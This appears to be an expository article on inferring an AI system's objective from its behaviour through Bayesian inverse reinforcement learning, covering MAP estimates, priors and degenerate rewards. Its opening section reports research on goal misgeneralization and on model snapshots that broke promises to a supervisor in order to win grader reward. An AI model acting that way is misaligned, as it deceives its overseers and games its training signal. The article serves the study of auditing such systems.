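# Inferring an AI system's objective from its behaviour: one best guess or an average over many

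## What does it mean to infer an AI system's objective from what it does?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out which goal would explain an agent's recorded behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed it in 1998, partly to help study people and animals, whose goals can't be observed directly. Engineers have since used IRL to pass human skills on to machines. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a project that inferred a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded behaviour and used them to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

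More recently, researchers have applied the method to AI systems. They try to infer a system's latent objective, which is the goal that its behaviour appears to serve and that nobody has written down where an observer could read it. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a numerical reward that the system receives for its actions, and training adjusts the system to make high reward more likely. But this does not guarantee that the system ends up pursuing the reward, so its objective may still need to be inferred even when developers know what they trained it for.

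*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, earns 10 points for reaching a coin, and earns nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but this remedy depends on someone thinking of the right variation beforehand. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows theoretically that such a mismatch is possible whenever training only approximately maximises expected reward.

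With language models the mismatch can be harder to see. An automated grader scores the model's outputs during training, and the model may learn to aim for a high score instead of the intended task. As long as the grader gives high scores to the intended behaviour, models with either aim act identically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, and fine-tuned copies on invented documents describing opposite grader preferences. One test forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% of the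 time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%.

Knowing the training signal is not enough to tell what objective a system is pursuing. An observer who has only the system's behaviour must infer the objective from it.

### A loop with three explanations

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (the situations a system can be in), actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the system uses to choose its actions. The objective is usually represented by a reward function R, which gives a number to each state or, in richer versions, to each combination of state, action and next state.

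Rewards that arrive later count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the value of a policy is the expected total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and an optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for a good policy. IRL starts from the policy, or from a sample of the behaviour it produces, and looks for the reward.

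*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a small example that shows why inferring an objective from behaviour is hard. The example is a Markov decision process with four states, s0 to s3. In s1, the system's usual action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. Every other action has a deterministic outcome. Under the observed policy, the system keeps returning to s1.

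One explanation is that the system returns to s1 because it values s1, as it would under a reward function R1 that is high at s1 and low elsewhere. But the system also has a fair chance of reaching s2 from s1, so a reward function R2 that is high at s2 explains the same behaviour. So does R3, which is high at s3. Watching the loop for longer does not help much, because a system with any of these goals would follow it in the same way.

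Now suppose an engineer adds an action that lets the system stay in s2 permanently. A system pursuing R2 would take it, and a system pursuing R1 or R3 would not. All three rewards fit the behaviour seen so far, but they don't all lead to the same choice when the new action is available. Langosco and colleagues had the same difficulty with their coin agent, whose behaviour fitted both "move right" and "head for a tall, left-facing wall". They had to run further experiments before they could favour the first description.

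### What behaviour leaves open

Several reward functions usually explain the same behaviour equally well, so the data alone cannot show which one is correct. This problem is called non-identifiability. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that there are typically infinitely many rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Arora and Doshi point out that one of them is a reward of zero everywhere. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy is optimal under some reward function, such as one that gives 1 for every action the policy might take and 0 for every other action.

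Some of this freedom comes from changes to the reward that leave the ranking of policies the same. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one such change. Adding a constant c to every reward is another, as long as the process never ends, because it raises the value of every policy by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). If the system can end an episode early, the constant does matter, because a bonus for every step gives the system a reason to keep going.

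Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and form a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The new reward pays the system for entering states with a high Φ and charges it for leaving them. Over a whole run these payments cancel. The γΦ(s′) that the system collects on entering a state meets a charge of Φ(s′) on the following step, which the discount shrinks by exactly γ. All that survives is −Φ of the starting state, and no action can change that. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit the idea to Ng and colleagues, who proved in 1999 that shaping always preserves the set of optimal policies. Adding a constant is the special case in which Φ is the same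 everywhere.

A larger gap concerns situations the observer never saw. An optimal system may visit only a few of the states it could reach. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in the remaining states could then be almost anything, as long as it would not have led the system to visit them.

Even in familiar situations, behaviour does not fully determine the reward when the reward depends on how an action turns out. For example, a lever might have two equally likely outcomes. A reward of 1 for each outcome and a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other both make the lever worth 1 on average, so they lead to the same behaviour. But if the lever is moved to a place where only one outcome ever occurs, the two rewards give it different values. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action whose transition probabilities differ in the new environment, a reward that fits the old behaviour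 perfectly can assign any expected value.

Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter to an auditor, meaning someone who inspects a system to predict how it will act. Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer to the question at hand. If the question is what an optimal system would do somewhere new, positive scaling doesn't change the answer, and neither does shaping as long as the discount factor stays the same. Both can still mislead an auditor who reads the reward values directly. A shaped reward, for example, may assign high values to states that the system merely passes through. Ambiguity about unvisited states, traded-off outcomes and the three explanations of the loop does matter, because it changes predictions in new situations, where an auditor needs them most.

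### Putting probabilities on objectives

Ramachandran and Amir's response was to stop asking for a single reward and to put a probability on each candidate. Bayes' rule gives the recipe:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

D is the observed behaviour, for example a list of states and the action taken in each. P(R) is the prior, the probability of the reward function R before observing the behaviour. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a system pursuing R would have behaved this way. P(R | D) is the posterior, the probability of R after observing the behaviour. P(D) is the same for every candidate reward function and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

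The ratio of two candidates' posteriors is the ratio of their likelihoods times the ratio of their priors. If both candidates make the behaviour equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the posterior ratio equals the prior ratio however much of the same behaviour the observer collects. The choice of prior therefore matters. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer with no opinion, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior (both peaked at zero) when most states probably have negligible reward, and a Beta prior when a few states are probably goals and the rest are not.

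The likelihood needs an assumption about how reliably the system acts on its objective. Most of the work in this area uses the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; R))

- Q(s, a; R) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally under R from then on.
- exp is the exponential function, and the sum in the denominator runs over every available action b, so that the probabilities add up to one.
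- β, which is zero or greater, says how reliably the system picks good actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes close to always choosing the best action.

If two actions differ in Q by 1, the system picks the better one about 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. Assuming the policy stays fixed, the likelihood of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of the actions taken at each step.

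Mistakes are informative under this model because their frequency depends on how much the system stands to lose. Skalse and colleagues find that if β is known, a complete Boltzmann policy determines the reward except for shaping and the trading-off of outcomes. If β is unknown, the reward's scale is again undetermined, since doubling every reward and halving β gives identical behaviour. The model also assumes that the system errs in one particular way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) instead treats the agent's planning method as a second unknown, to estimate alongside the reward.

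For language models the data often come as comparisons between two outputs. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, treat a prompt as the state and the model's completion as a single action, and use the Bradley-Terry model:

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻ | R) = σ(β × (R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)))

o⁺ and o⁻ are two completions of the same prompt, R(o) is the reward of a completion, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. As before, β sets how sharply the preference responds to a difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The preference formula is the Boltzmann formula with two options and no later steps. In the main experiment, o⁺ came from a model trained to reduce toxic language and o⁻ from the same model before that training. The reward was a weighted sum of numerical features of the text, so inferring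 the objective meant inferring the weights.

### Mode, mean and spread

A posterior over many reward functions is awkward to report, and it can be summarised in more than one way. The table below uses invented numbers for the earlier example of the loop. Three candidate reward functions start with equal priors, and the observed behaviour is slightly more likely under R1 than under the others.

| | Reward at s1 | Reward at s2 | Reward at s3 | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
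|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| R2 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 1/3 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| R3 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Posterior mean | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 | | | |
| Posterior variance | 24.0 | 18.8 | 15.4 | | | |

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the candidate with the highest posterior probability, in this case R1. (With a continuous range of candidates, it is the point where the posterior density peaks.) The MAP estimate is a point estimate, meaning a single reward function. An auditor who reported R1 would name s1 as the state the system values, although 60% of the probability lies on candidates under which s1 is worth nothing.

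The posterior mean averages the candidate reward functions, weighting each by its posterior probability. For s2 that gives 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.5, the highest of the three averages, so the mean ranks s2 first, whereas the MAP estimate ranks s1 first. The mean is nearly flat, though, and matches none of the candidates.

The posterior variance measures how much the candidates differ. It is the average squared distance from the mean, again weighted by posterior probability. For s1 it is 24, or a typical deviation of about 4.9 around a mean of 4.0, so the observer knows very little about what s1 is worth. Bou and colleagues use this spread as a direct measure of non-identifiability, because a wide posterior indicates that many different rewards are consistent with the behaviour.

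Researchers have disagreed from early on about how to summarise the probability distribution over a system's possible objectives. Ramachandran and Amir preferred the mean because posteriors in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) typically have several peaks, and the highest one represents the rest poorly. Choi and Kim chose the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single most probable objective, and showed that most earlier IRL algorithms fit into that framework. When many objectives explain what a system does, should an investigator report the most probable one, or keep the whole distribution and either average over it or use its spread? When does either approach produce an objective that is empty, extreme or useless for predicting what the system will do next?

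## Why does an empty objective fit any behaviour, and how do methods rule it out?

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything a system does. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out exactly which rewards explain a given policy, called this degeneracy a key issue, and suggested "natural heuristics" for removing it. Later researchers found other ways to remove it, and the reward an observer infers depends partly on which way they choose.

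### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the observer knows the policy and the transition probabilities. Call the policy's action in every state a₁, even if the physical action differs between states. Let P₁ be the matrix whose row for each state lists the probability of each next state after a₁, and let P_a be the same matrix for another action a. R and V list the rewards and values, with one entry per state.

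A state's value under the policy is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V = R + γP₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action would improve on it in any state. Taking a₁ is worth R + γP₁V. Taking a once and then returning to the policy is worth R + γP_aV. R cancels, the discount factor divides out, and what remains is P₁V ≥ P_aV. Substituting the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

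(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Oh's university lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the central step in a few lines. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) inequalities, each linear in the rewards. Choi and Kim state the condition for rewards that can also depend on the action, and they call the set of rewards that satisfy it the reward optimality region.

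Every constant reward lies in this region because it gives every state the same value. Each row of a transition matrix sums to one, so P₁V and P_aV both equal V and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. This holds whichever action a₁ is, so a constant reward, including zero, makes every policy optimal.

A world with two states, A and B, illustrates the region. From either state, the system can choose A or B as its next state, and the observed system always chooses B. The condition is then V(B) ≥ V(A). Both states lead to B under this policy, so their values differ only by their immediate rewards, and the condition reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). Rewards of 1 at B and 0 at A satisfy it, as do 0 at B and −1 at A, and 7 at both. Constant rewards lie on the edge of the region, where the observed policy is optimal but ties with every other policy.

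If rewards depend only on states, some behaviour fits only a constant reward. Suppose the system alternates between A and B forever. Its choice in A requires V(B) ≥ V(A) and its choice in B requires V(A) ≥ V(B), so the two values must be equal, and therefore the two rewards as well. A reward for the act of switching would also explain the alternation, but it depends on more than the state.

### Asking for a gap

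Ng and Russell's remedy was to look inside the region for the reward that best separates the observed policy from its rivals. Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), write one version as a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

maximise Σ_s min_a [(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

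subject to the optimality inequalities and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state. The first sum adds up, over all states, the gap between the observed action and the next-best one. The second penalises large rewards, and λ sets how heavily. R_max is a cap, without which the programme could keep enlarging the gap by multiplying every reward by a bigger number.

The zero reward has no gap and no penalty, so it scores 0. The programme rejects it only if another reward has a gap larger than its penalty. In the two-state world the gap is R(B) − R(A) in each state, so the score is 2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|). With a cap of 1 and λ = 1, the best reward is −1 at A and 1 at B, which scores 2. With λ = 3 that reward scores −2, and the zero reward scores highest. The two tie at λ = 2. The size penalty can therefore bring back the empty objective the gap was meant to exclude, and when it doesn't,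 the programme can push the rewards to the cap.

Komanduru and Honorio propose a stricter rule, which requires every gap to be at least 1 and then minimises the total size of the rewards. No constant reward, including zero, can meet this requirement. The threshold of 1 only sets the units, because any reward whose gaps are all positive can be scaled up to meet it. But the rule has no solution for behaviour such as the endless alternation between A and B, because no reward on states makes that behaviour strictly better than its rivals.

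A margin is useful in practice because an observer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities, and a reward on the edge of the region may fall outside it once the estimates improve. Komanduru and Honorio assume that some reward of total size 1 gives a gap of at least β in every comparison (their β is unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann model). They prove that if the estimation error in the coefficients of the inequalities is at most β/2, the reward their method finds also makes the policy optimal under the true probabilities. As β shrinks towards zero, the number of samples needed for this guarantee grows without limit.

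Maximum-margin planning, which Ratliff and colleagues introduced in 2006, sets a different margin for each rival policy. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether a state is on a road. As Arora and Doshi describe, the analyst also chooses a loss, which measures how far a rival's visits to states depart from the observed ones. The observed behaviour must outscore each rival by at least that rival's loss, so a rival with a loss of 8 must score at least 8 points lower. If all the weights are zero, every policy scores the same, which violates these constraints. In practice the method penalises violations rather than forbidding them, because recorded behaviour is seldom perfectly consistent. If the penalty is too small, the method can select all-zero weights again.

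Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, compare the observed behaviour with a single policy that is worse on purpose. Their observer has only a fixed set of recorded trajectories. From these they estimate the whole set of rewards under which the behaviour is close to optimal, a set that always includes zero. They then choose the member that maximises

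Σ r(s, a) × (d_obs(s, a) − d_worse(s, a))

with every reward between −1 and 1. Here d(s, a) is the share of its discounted time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. A policy that picks actions at random will usually serve as the worse one. The shares add up to one for both policies, so a constant reward gives a total of exactly zero. Any reward that favours the observed behaviour over the random one beats it.

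In the two-state world, with γ = 0.9 and a start in A, the observed system spends 10% of its discounted time in A and 90% in B. A random policy spends 55% in A and 45% in B. If the reward depends only on the state, a reward of 1 at B and 0 at A gives the observed system a total margin of 0.45 over the random policy. Changing the reward at A to −1 raises the margin to 0.90, so the rule again selects rewards at the limits of the allowed range.

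Kim and colleagues also have to choose a tolerance for how far the behaviour may fall short of optimal. They warn that if it is too tight, only trivial rewards may be left. In simulations with ten states and two actions, the smaller of the two tolerances they tried gave better results. Another of their choices automatically gives a reward of zero to any combination of state and action that never appears in the data.

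### Asking for a prediction

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, excludes zero without asking for a gap. The observer counts how much of each feature the recorded trajectories contain on average. Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce those averages, and the method takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is otherwise as close to random as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has the form

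P(τ) ∝ exp(w · f(τ))

where τ is a trajectory, f(τ) lists its feature totals and w lists the weights. The weights act as the reward, so that each extra point makes a trajectory exponentially more likely.

With all weights at zero, every trajectory is equally likely. Suppose an observer records 100 short runs from A, each with a single decision, and 90 of them end in B. A weight of zero on ending in B predicts that 50 will. To predict 90, the weight has to be ln 9, or about 2.2. If 50 runs had ended in B, the best weight would be zero, and if all 100 had, it would grow without limit. If all trajectories have the same length, any other constant reward fails too, because adding the same amount to every trajectory's total reward doesn't change the prediction.

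This protection depends on which features the method uses. Over a long run, the system that alternates between A and B spends half its time in each state, and so does a system that chooses between them at random. If the only features are visits to A and visits to B, the weights stay close to zero even though the alternating system's behaviour is perfectly regular.

Arora and Doshi say that margin methods introduce a bias into the learned reward, and that researchers turned to maximum entropy to avoid it. The maximum entropy principle adds as little as possible beyond the constraints, but the analyst still chooses the features and assumes that the system's departures from the best trajectory follow the exponential pattern. The method also gives only a point estimate of the objective, because it returns one set of weights and its probability distribution is over trajectories rather than objectives.

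### When the classifier can no longer tell

Adversarial methods train two models against each other. An imitator learns to behave like the observed system, while a classifier takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the system rather than the imitator. The imitator earns more reward when the classifier assigns its actions a higher D. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, this reward can take the form −log(1 − D).

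Once the imitator's behaviour matches the system's, the classifier can do no better than output D = ½ for every state and action. The reward is then log 2, about 0.69, everywhere, so successful training ends with a constant reward, which is a trivial objective. The classifier's rewards varied earlier in training, but they reflected the imitator's mistakes at the time and were not a stable account of what the system seeks.

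Whether this matters depends on what the observer wants. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) separates methods that replicate behaviour directly from methods that learn the hidden objective behind it, and lists generative adversarial imitation learning in the second group. Someone who only wants a good copy of the behaviour can discard the final reward, but an auditor has to keep it because it is what they were looking for.

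Fu and colleagues addressed the problem in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They built the imitator's own action probabilities π(a | s), which the experimenter can compute, into the classifier:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The classifier learns f, and when D reaches ½, exp(f) must equal π, so f = log π(a | s). If the imitator takes one action 73% of the time and the other 27%, f is about −0.31 for the first and −1.31 for the second. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 would infer the same difference of about 1 in long-run value from those frequencies. At the end of training, f is therefore the same for every action only if the behaviour is uniformly random.

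However, this f mostly restates the policy. Under the noisy-choice assumption, it equals the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with each state's value as the potential. Those values depend on the environment, so f may mislead in a new one. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), so that h could absorb the shaping and g could represent the reward. They proved that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic and the states are linked closely enough. The analyst again supplies the restriction to state rewards.

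### The same methods as MAP estimates

These rules look unlike one another, but most combine a measure of how well a reward fits the behaviour with some preference among rewards. Choi and Kim recognised the two parts of Bayes' rule in this. They replaced the Boltzmann likelihood with a more general one,

P(D | R) ∝ exp(β f(D; R))

where D is once more the recorded behaviour and f is now whatever measure of fit a method uses. Taking the logarithm of the posterior gives βf(D; R) + log P(R), so the MAP estimate maximises fit plus preference. Their theorem matches five older methods to a particular f and a particular prior. The last column of the table follows from their definitions.

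| Method | Measure of fit f | Prior | How a reward of zero scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories | Value of the observed behaviour minus the best achievable value | Uniform | Ties for best |
| Maximum-margin planning without its loss | The same shortfall, with a linear or squared penalty | Gaussian | Best outright, if the prior peaks at zero |
| Multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning | Smallest advantage, over all features, of the reward's optimal policy over the observed behaviour | Uniform | Depends on which of the tied policies the solver returns |
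| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference between the policy that the reward implies and the observed one | Uniform | Badly, unless the behaviour is random |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Log-probability of the observed trajectories | Uniform | Badly, unless the behaviour looks random |

The first two rows show a limit of the theorem, which is that calling a method a MAP estimate doesn't explain how it avoids a trivial answer. Apart from sampling error, the measure of fit is at most zero, because no behaviour can be worth more than the best achievable value. A reward of zero always reaches that maximum. A uniform prior leaves it tied with any other reward that does, and a Gaussian prior centred on zero favours it. The theorem covers maximum-margin planning only when its loss, the part that excludes a reward of zero, is removed. In the last two rows, the methods avoid the trivial answer because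 their likelihood treats a reward of zero as a prediction of random behaviour.

Ramachandran and Amir had made a narrower connection four years earlier, in their Theorem 2. It concerns Ng and Russell's method for an observer who has the complete policy, and it applies when that policy is optimal. The method is then equivalent, they state, to a MAP estimate with a Laplace prior:

P(R(s) = r) = (1/2σ) exp(−|r| / 2σ)

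The logarithm of this prior is −|r|/(2σ) plus a constant. Summing this over states gives the size penalty in the linear programme, with 1/(2σ) in place of λ. A smaller σ penalises large rewards more heavily.

Ramachandran and Amir give no proof, and the theorem explains the penalty better than it explains the preference for a wide gap between the observed action and the alternatives. A Boltzmann likelihood also favours a wider gap, but the benefit levels off as the probability of the observed action approaches one, while the linear programme counts every additional unit of gap in full.

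### What the rule adds to the behaviour

In the two-state world, the optimality inequalities establish only that the system values B at least as much as A. The linear programme returns −1 at A and 1 at B if λ is 1, and zero at both if λ is 3. Komanduru and Honorio's rule is satisfied equally by 0 at A and 1 at B or by −1 at A and 0 at B, because both have the same total size. An auditor who took −1 at A as a finding would report that the system is averse to A, but its behaviour is equally consistent with being indifferent to A and liking B.

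Komanduru and Honorio make a similar point about Ng and Russell's gap and size penalty, which they describe as "choices made by the authors" to obtain a unique solution, though their own margin is also a choice. Margin methods reject a constant reward because it doesn't distinguish one policy from another, but it could still be the true reward.

A better argument for rejecting a zero reward is that an indifferent system would be unlikely to go to B every time by chance. Maximum-entropy IRL relies on this argument, which is often reasonable but assumes that indifferent systems choose at random. A program that always takes the first action on its list behaves consistently even though it is indifferent to where it ends up. A method that equates indifference with randomness would infer that the program has a goal.

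An experimenter can test that assumption by swapping the controls, so the action that led to B now leads to A. The program with the fixed habit will end up in A, but a system that values B and knows about the swap will change its action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a more general result for systems whose choices are noisy in the way maximum-entropy methods assume. Behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant if the system pursues the same reward in both.

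## Does the most probable objective collapse onto a trivial or extreme one?

The most probable objective, or maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, can be trivial or extreme, but it doesn't have to be either. It depends on how the observer models mistakes, which prior they choose and what the recorded behaviour covers. An example with two features shows how each of these affects the estimate.

### Ten consistent choices

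Suppose a system chooses between two outputs ten times. In every pair, one output has one more unit of feature A, such as politeness, and the system always picks that output. Feature B, such as length, is the same for both outputs in every pair. The observer assumes, as Bou and colleagues do, that the reward is a weighted sum, here w_A × A + w_B × B, and tries to infer the two weights.

The feature difference is (1, 0) in each pair, so under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the chance of picking the output with more A is σ(w_A). The probability of all ten choices is σ(w_A)¹⁰, which does not depend on the weight on B.

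| Weight on A | Chance of picking more A in one pair | Probability of ten out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.62 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.9995 |

A weight of zero would tie for the best fit if the observer assumed perfectly optimal choices. Here it predicts coin flips, which would produce this record with probability 1 in 1,024. The fit keeps improving as the weight increases, so there is no best weight.

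### Why consistent behaviour gives infinite weights

The same problem arises in logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum and the function σ to predict yes-or-no outcomes. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of weights that makes the data most probable, with no prior. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) explains that a finite estimate exists only if the data overlap, meaning that every set of weights except all zeros classifies at least one case correctly and at least one incorrectly. In the ten-pair example, a positive weight on A classifies every pair correctly, so no finite estimate exists.

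Overlap can fail even in a large dataset. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports infinite estimates in a closely related model fitted to about 5.5 million observations with 37 predictors. More features make the problem more likely. If there are no more pairs than features, and no pair's feature difference is a linear combination of the others, some set of weights fits every choice perfectly, even if the system chose at random.

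An observer who gives each output its own score, instead of using features, has a similar problem. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that an output that wins every comparison gets an infinite score. Scores are finite only if, for every way of splitting the outputs into two groups, each group contains an output that has beaten one in the other group.

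The effect also appears in language-model training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, and treats the change in an output's log-probability during training as its implied reward. A parameter β is meant to keep the model close to its starting point. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) argues that when one output is always preferred to the other, the implied difference in reward tends to infinity whatever the value of β.

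An infinite weight does not prove that the system would always choose more A. A system that chose it only 90% of the time would still produce ten out of ten about 35% of the time. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) makes the general point that separated data are not evidence for probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. They show only that the fit keeps improving as the weights grow in some direction.

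One remedy is to limit the range, as Choi and Kim do by capping the size of each reward. In the ten-pair example, a uniform prior between −5 and 5 gives a MAP estimate of 5 for A, and a uniform prior between −10 and 10 gives 10. Every permitted weight on B ties for best. A computer search that starts with zero on B will leave it there because changing it doesn't improve the fit, so the zero in the final answer would come from the starting point.

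A more flexible reward can fit the observed behaviour by merely restating it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that if nothing fixes the reward's baseline, one best-fitting solution is the logarithm of the observed policy. Adversarial training can produce a similar reward. The logarithm is still enough to compare the values of policies, but for a system that always takes the same action it is also extreme, with a reward of 0 for that action and minus infinity for every other.

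### What a normal prior adds

*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) traces the infinite scores to an unstated prior. Maximum likelihood amounts to assuming that all values are equally plausible, which puts almost all of the prior weight on enormous ones. Suppose the observer instead gives each weight a standard normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

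10 log σ(w_A) − w_A²/2 − w_B²/2

At the peak, the slope is zero in both directions. For A this gives

w_A = 10(1 − σ(w_A))

which has the solution w_A ≈ 1.63. For B it gives w_B = 0. The MAP estimate is therefore about (1.63, 0), which predicts that the system picks the output with more A 84% of the time. This is neither a trivial objective nor an extreme one. It is also the only peak, since the log posterior curves downwards in every direction. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) proves a similar result for scores on individual outputs and adds that one new comparison can change them only by a limited amount.

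The size of the weight on A still depends heavily on the prior. A standard deviation of 2 gives a weight of 2.65, and one of 10 gives 5.25. The rankings paper has a more intuitive alternative, a prior equivalent to adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record. Here, that turns ten out of ten into eleven out of twelve and gives a weight of ln 11, or about 2.40.

The zero on B comes entirely from the prior. If the prior for B had been centred on 1, the MAP estimate would have been 1. Yet someone who reads (1.63, 0) in an audit is likely to conclude that the system's objective gives weight to politeness and none to length.

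That conclusion could lead to a bad prediction. Suppose the first output in a new pair has one more unit of A and the second has two more units of B. The MAP estimate predicts that the system will choose the first output 84% of the time. If the weight on B were actually 1, which is only one standard deviation from the centre of the prior, the system would choose the first output 41% of the time.

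A system that is indifferent to B would also get an estimate of zero. If it chose the output with more B in 50 out of 100 pairs that differed only in B, the posterior would peak at zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2. After the original ten pairs, the standard deviation for B is still 1, the same as before the observer saw any behaviour. The MAP estimate is zero in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish evidence of indifference from a lack of evidence.

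### How much evidence moves an estimate away from zero

With only a few pairs, a prior centred on zero keeps even the weight on A small. This effect, called shrinkage, works differently depending on the shape of the prior. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) explains that a normal prior is equivalent to a penalty on the squared weights, and a Laplace prior to a penalty on their absolute values. The next table compares a standard normal prior with a Laplace prior proportional to exp(−|w|).

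| Consistent pairs | MAP weight on A, normal prior | MAP weight on A, Laplace prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 4.60 |

A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so even one choice moves the estimate. A Laplace penalty of λ|w| has slope λ as soon as w leaves zero, while n consistent pairs improve the fit there at a rate of only n/2. The estimate therefore stays at exactly zero until n is greater than 2λ. With λ = 5, even ten choices out of ten would leave the weight on A at zero.

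Analysts often use Laplace priors because they produce exact zeros, which make it easy to list the features that seem to matter. Bou and colleagues suggest trying priors of this kind, which favour few non-zero weights, in future audits. If an auditor reported only the MAP estimate, a zero could mean that the feature plays no part in the system's objective, that the feature never varied, or that the evidence was too weak to overcome the prior's penalty.

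When the likelihood allows no mistakes, a prior centred on zero makes the most probable objective a reward of zero. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, assume that every observed action is optimal. The likelihood is 1 for rewards that make the observed policy optimal and 0 for the rest, so the MAP estimate is the permitted reward closest to the prior mean, which is zero if the prior is centred there.

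Other prior means can also give a constant reward. In the earlier two-state world, the system always goes to B and the permitted rewards satisfy R(B) ≥ R(A). If the prior has equal variances and is centred on 1 at A and 0 at B, the closest permitted reward is 0.5 at both. If it is centred on 0 at A and 1 at B, the observer gets the prior mean back unchanged.

### When the posterior has several peaks

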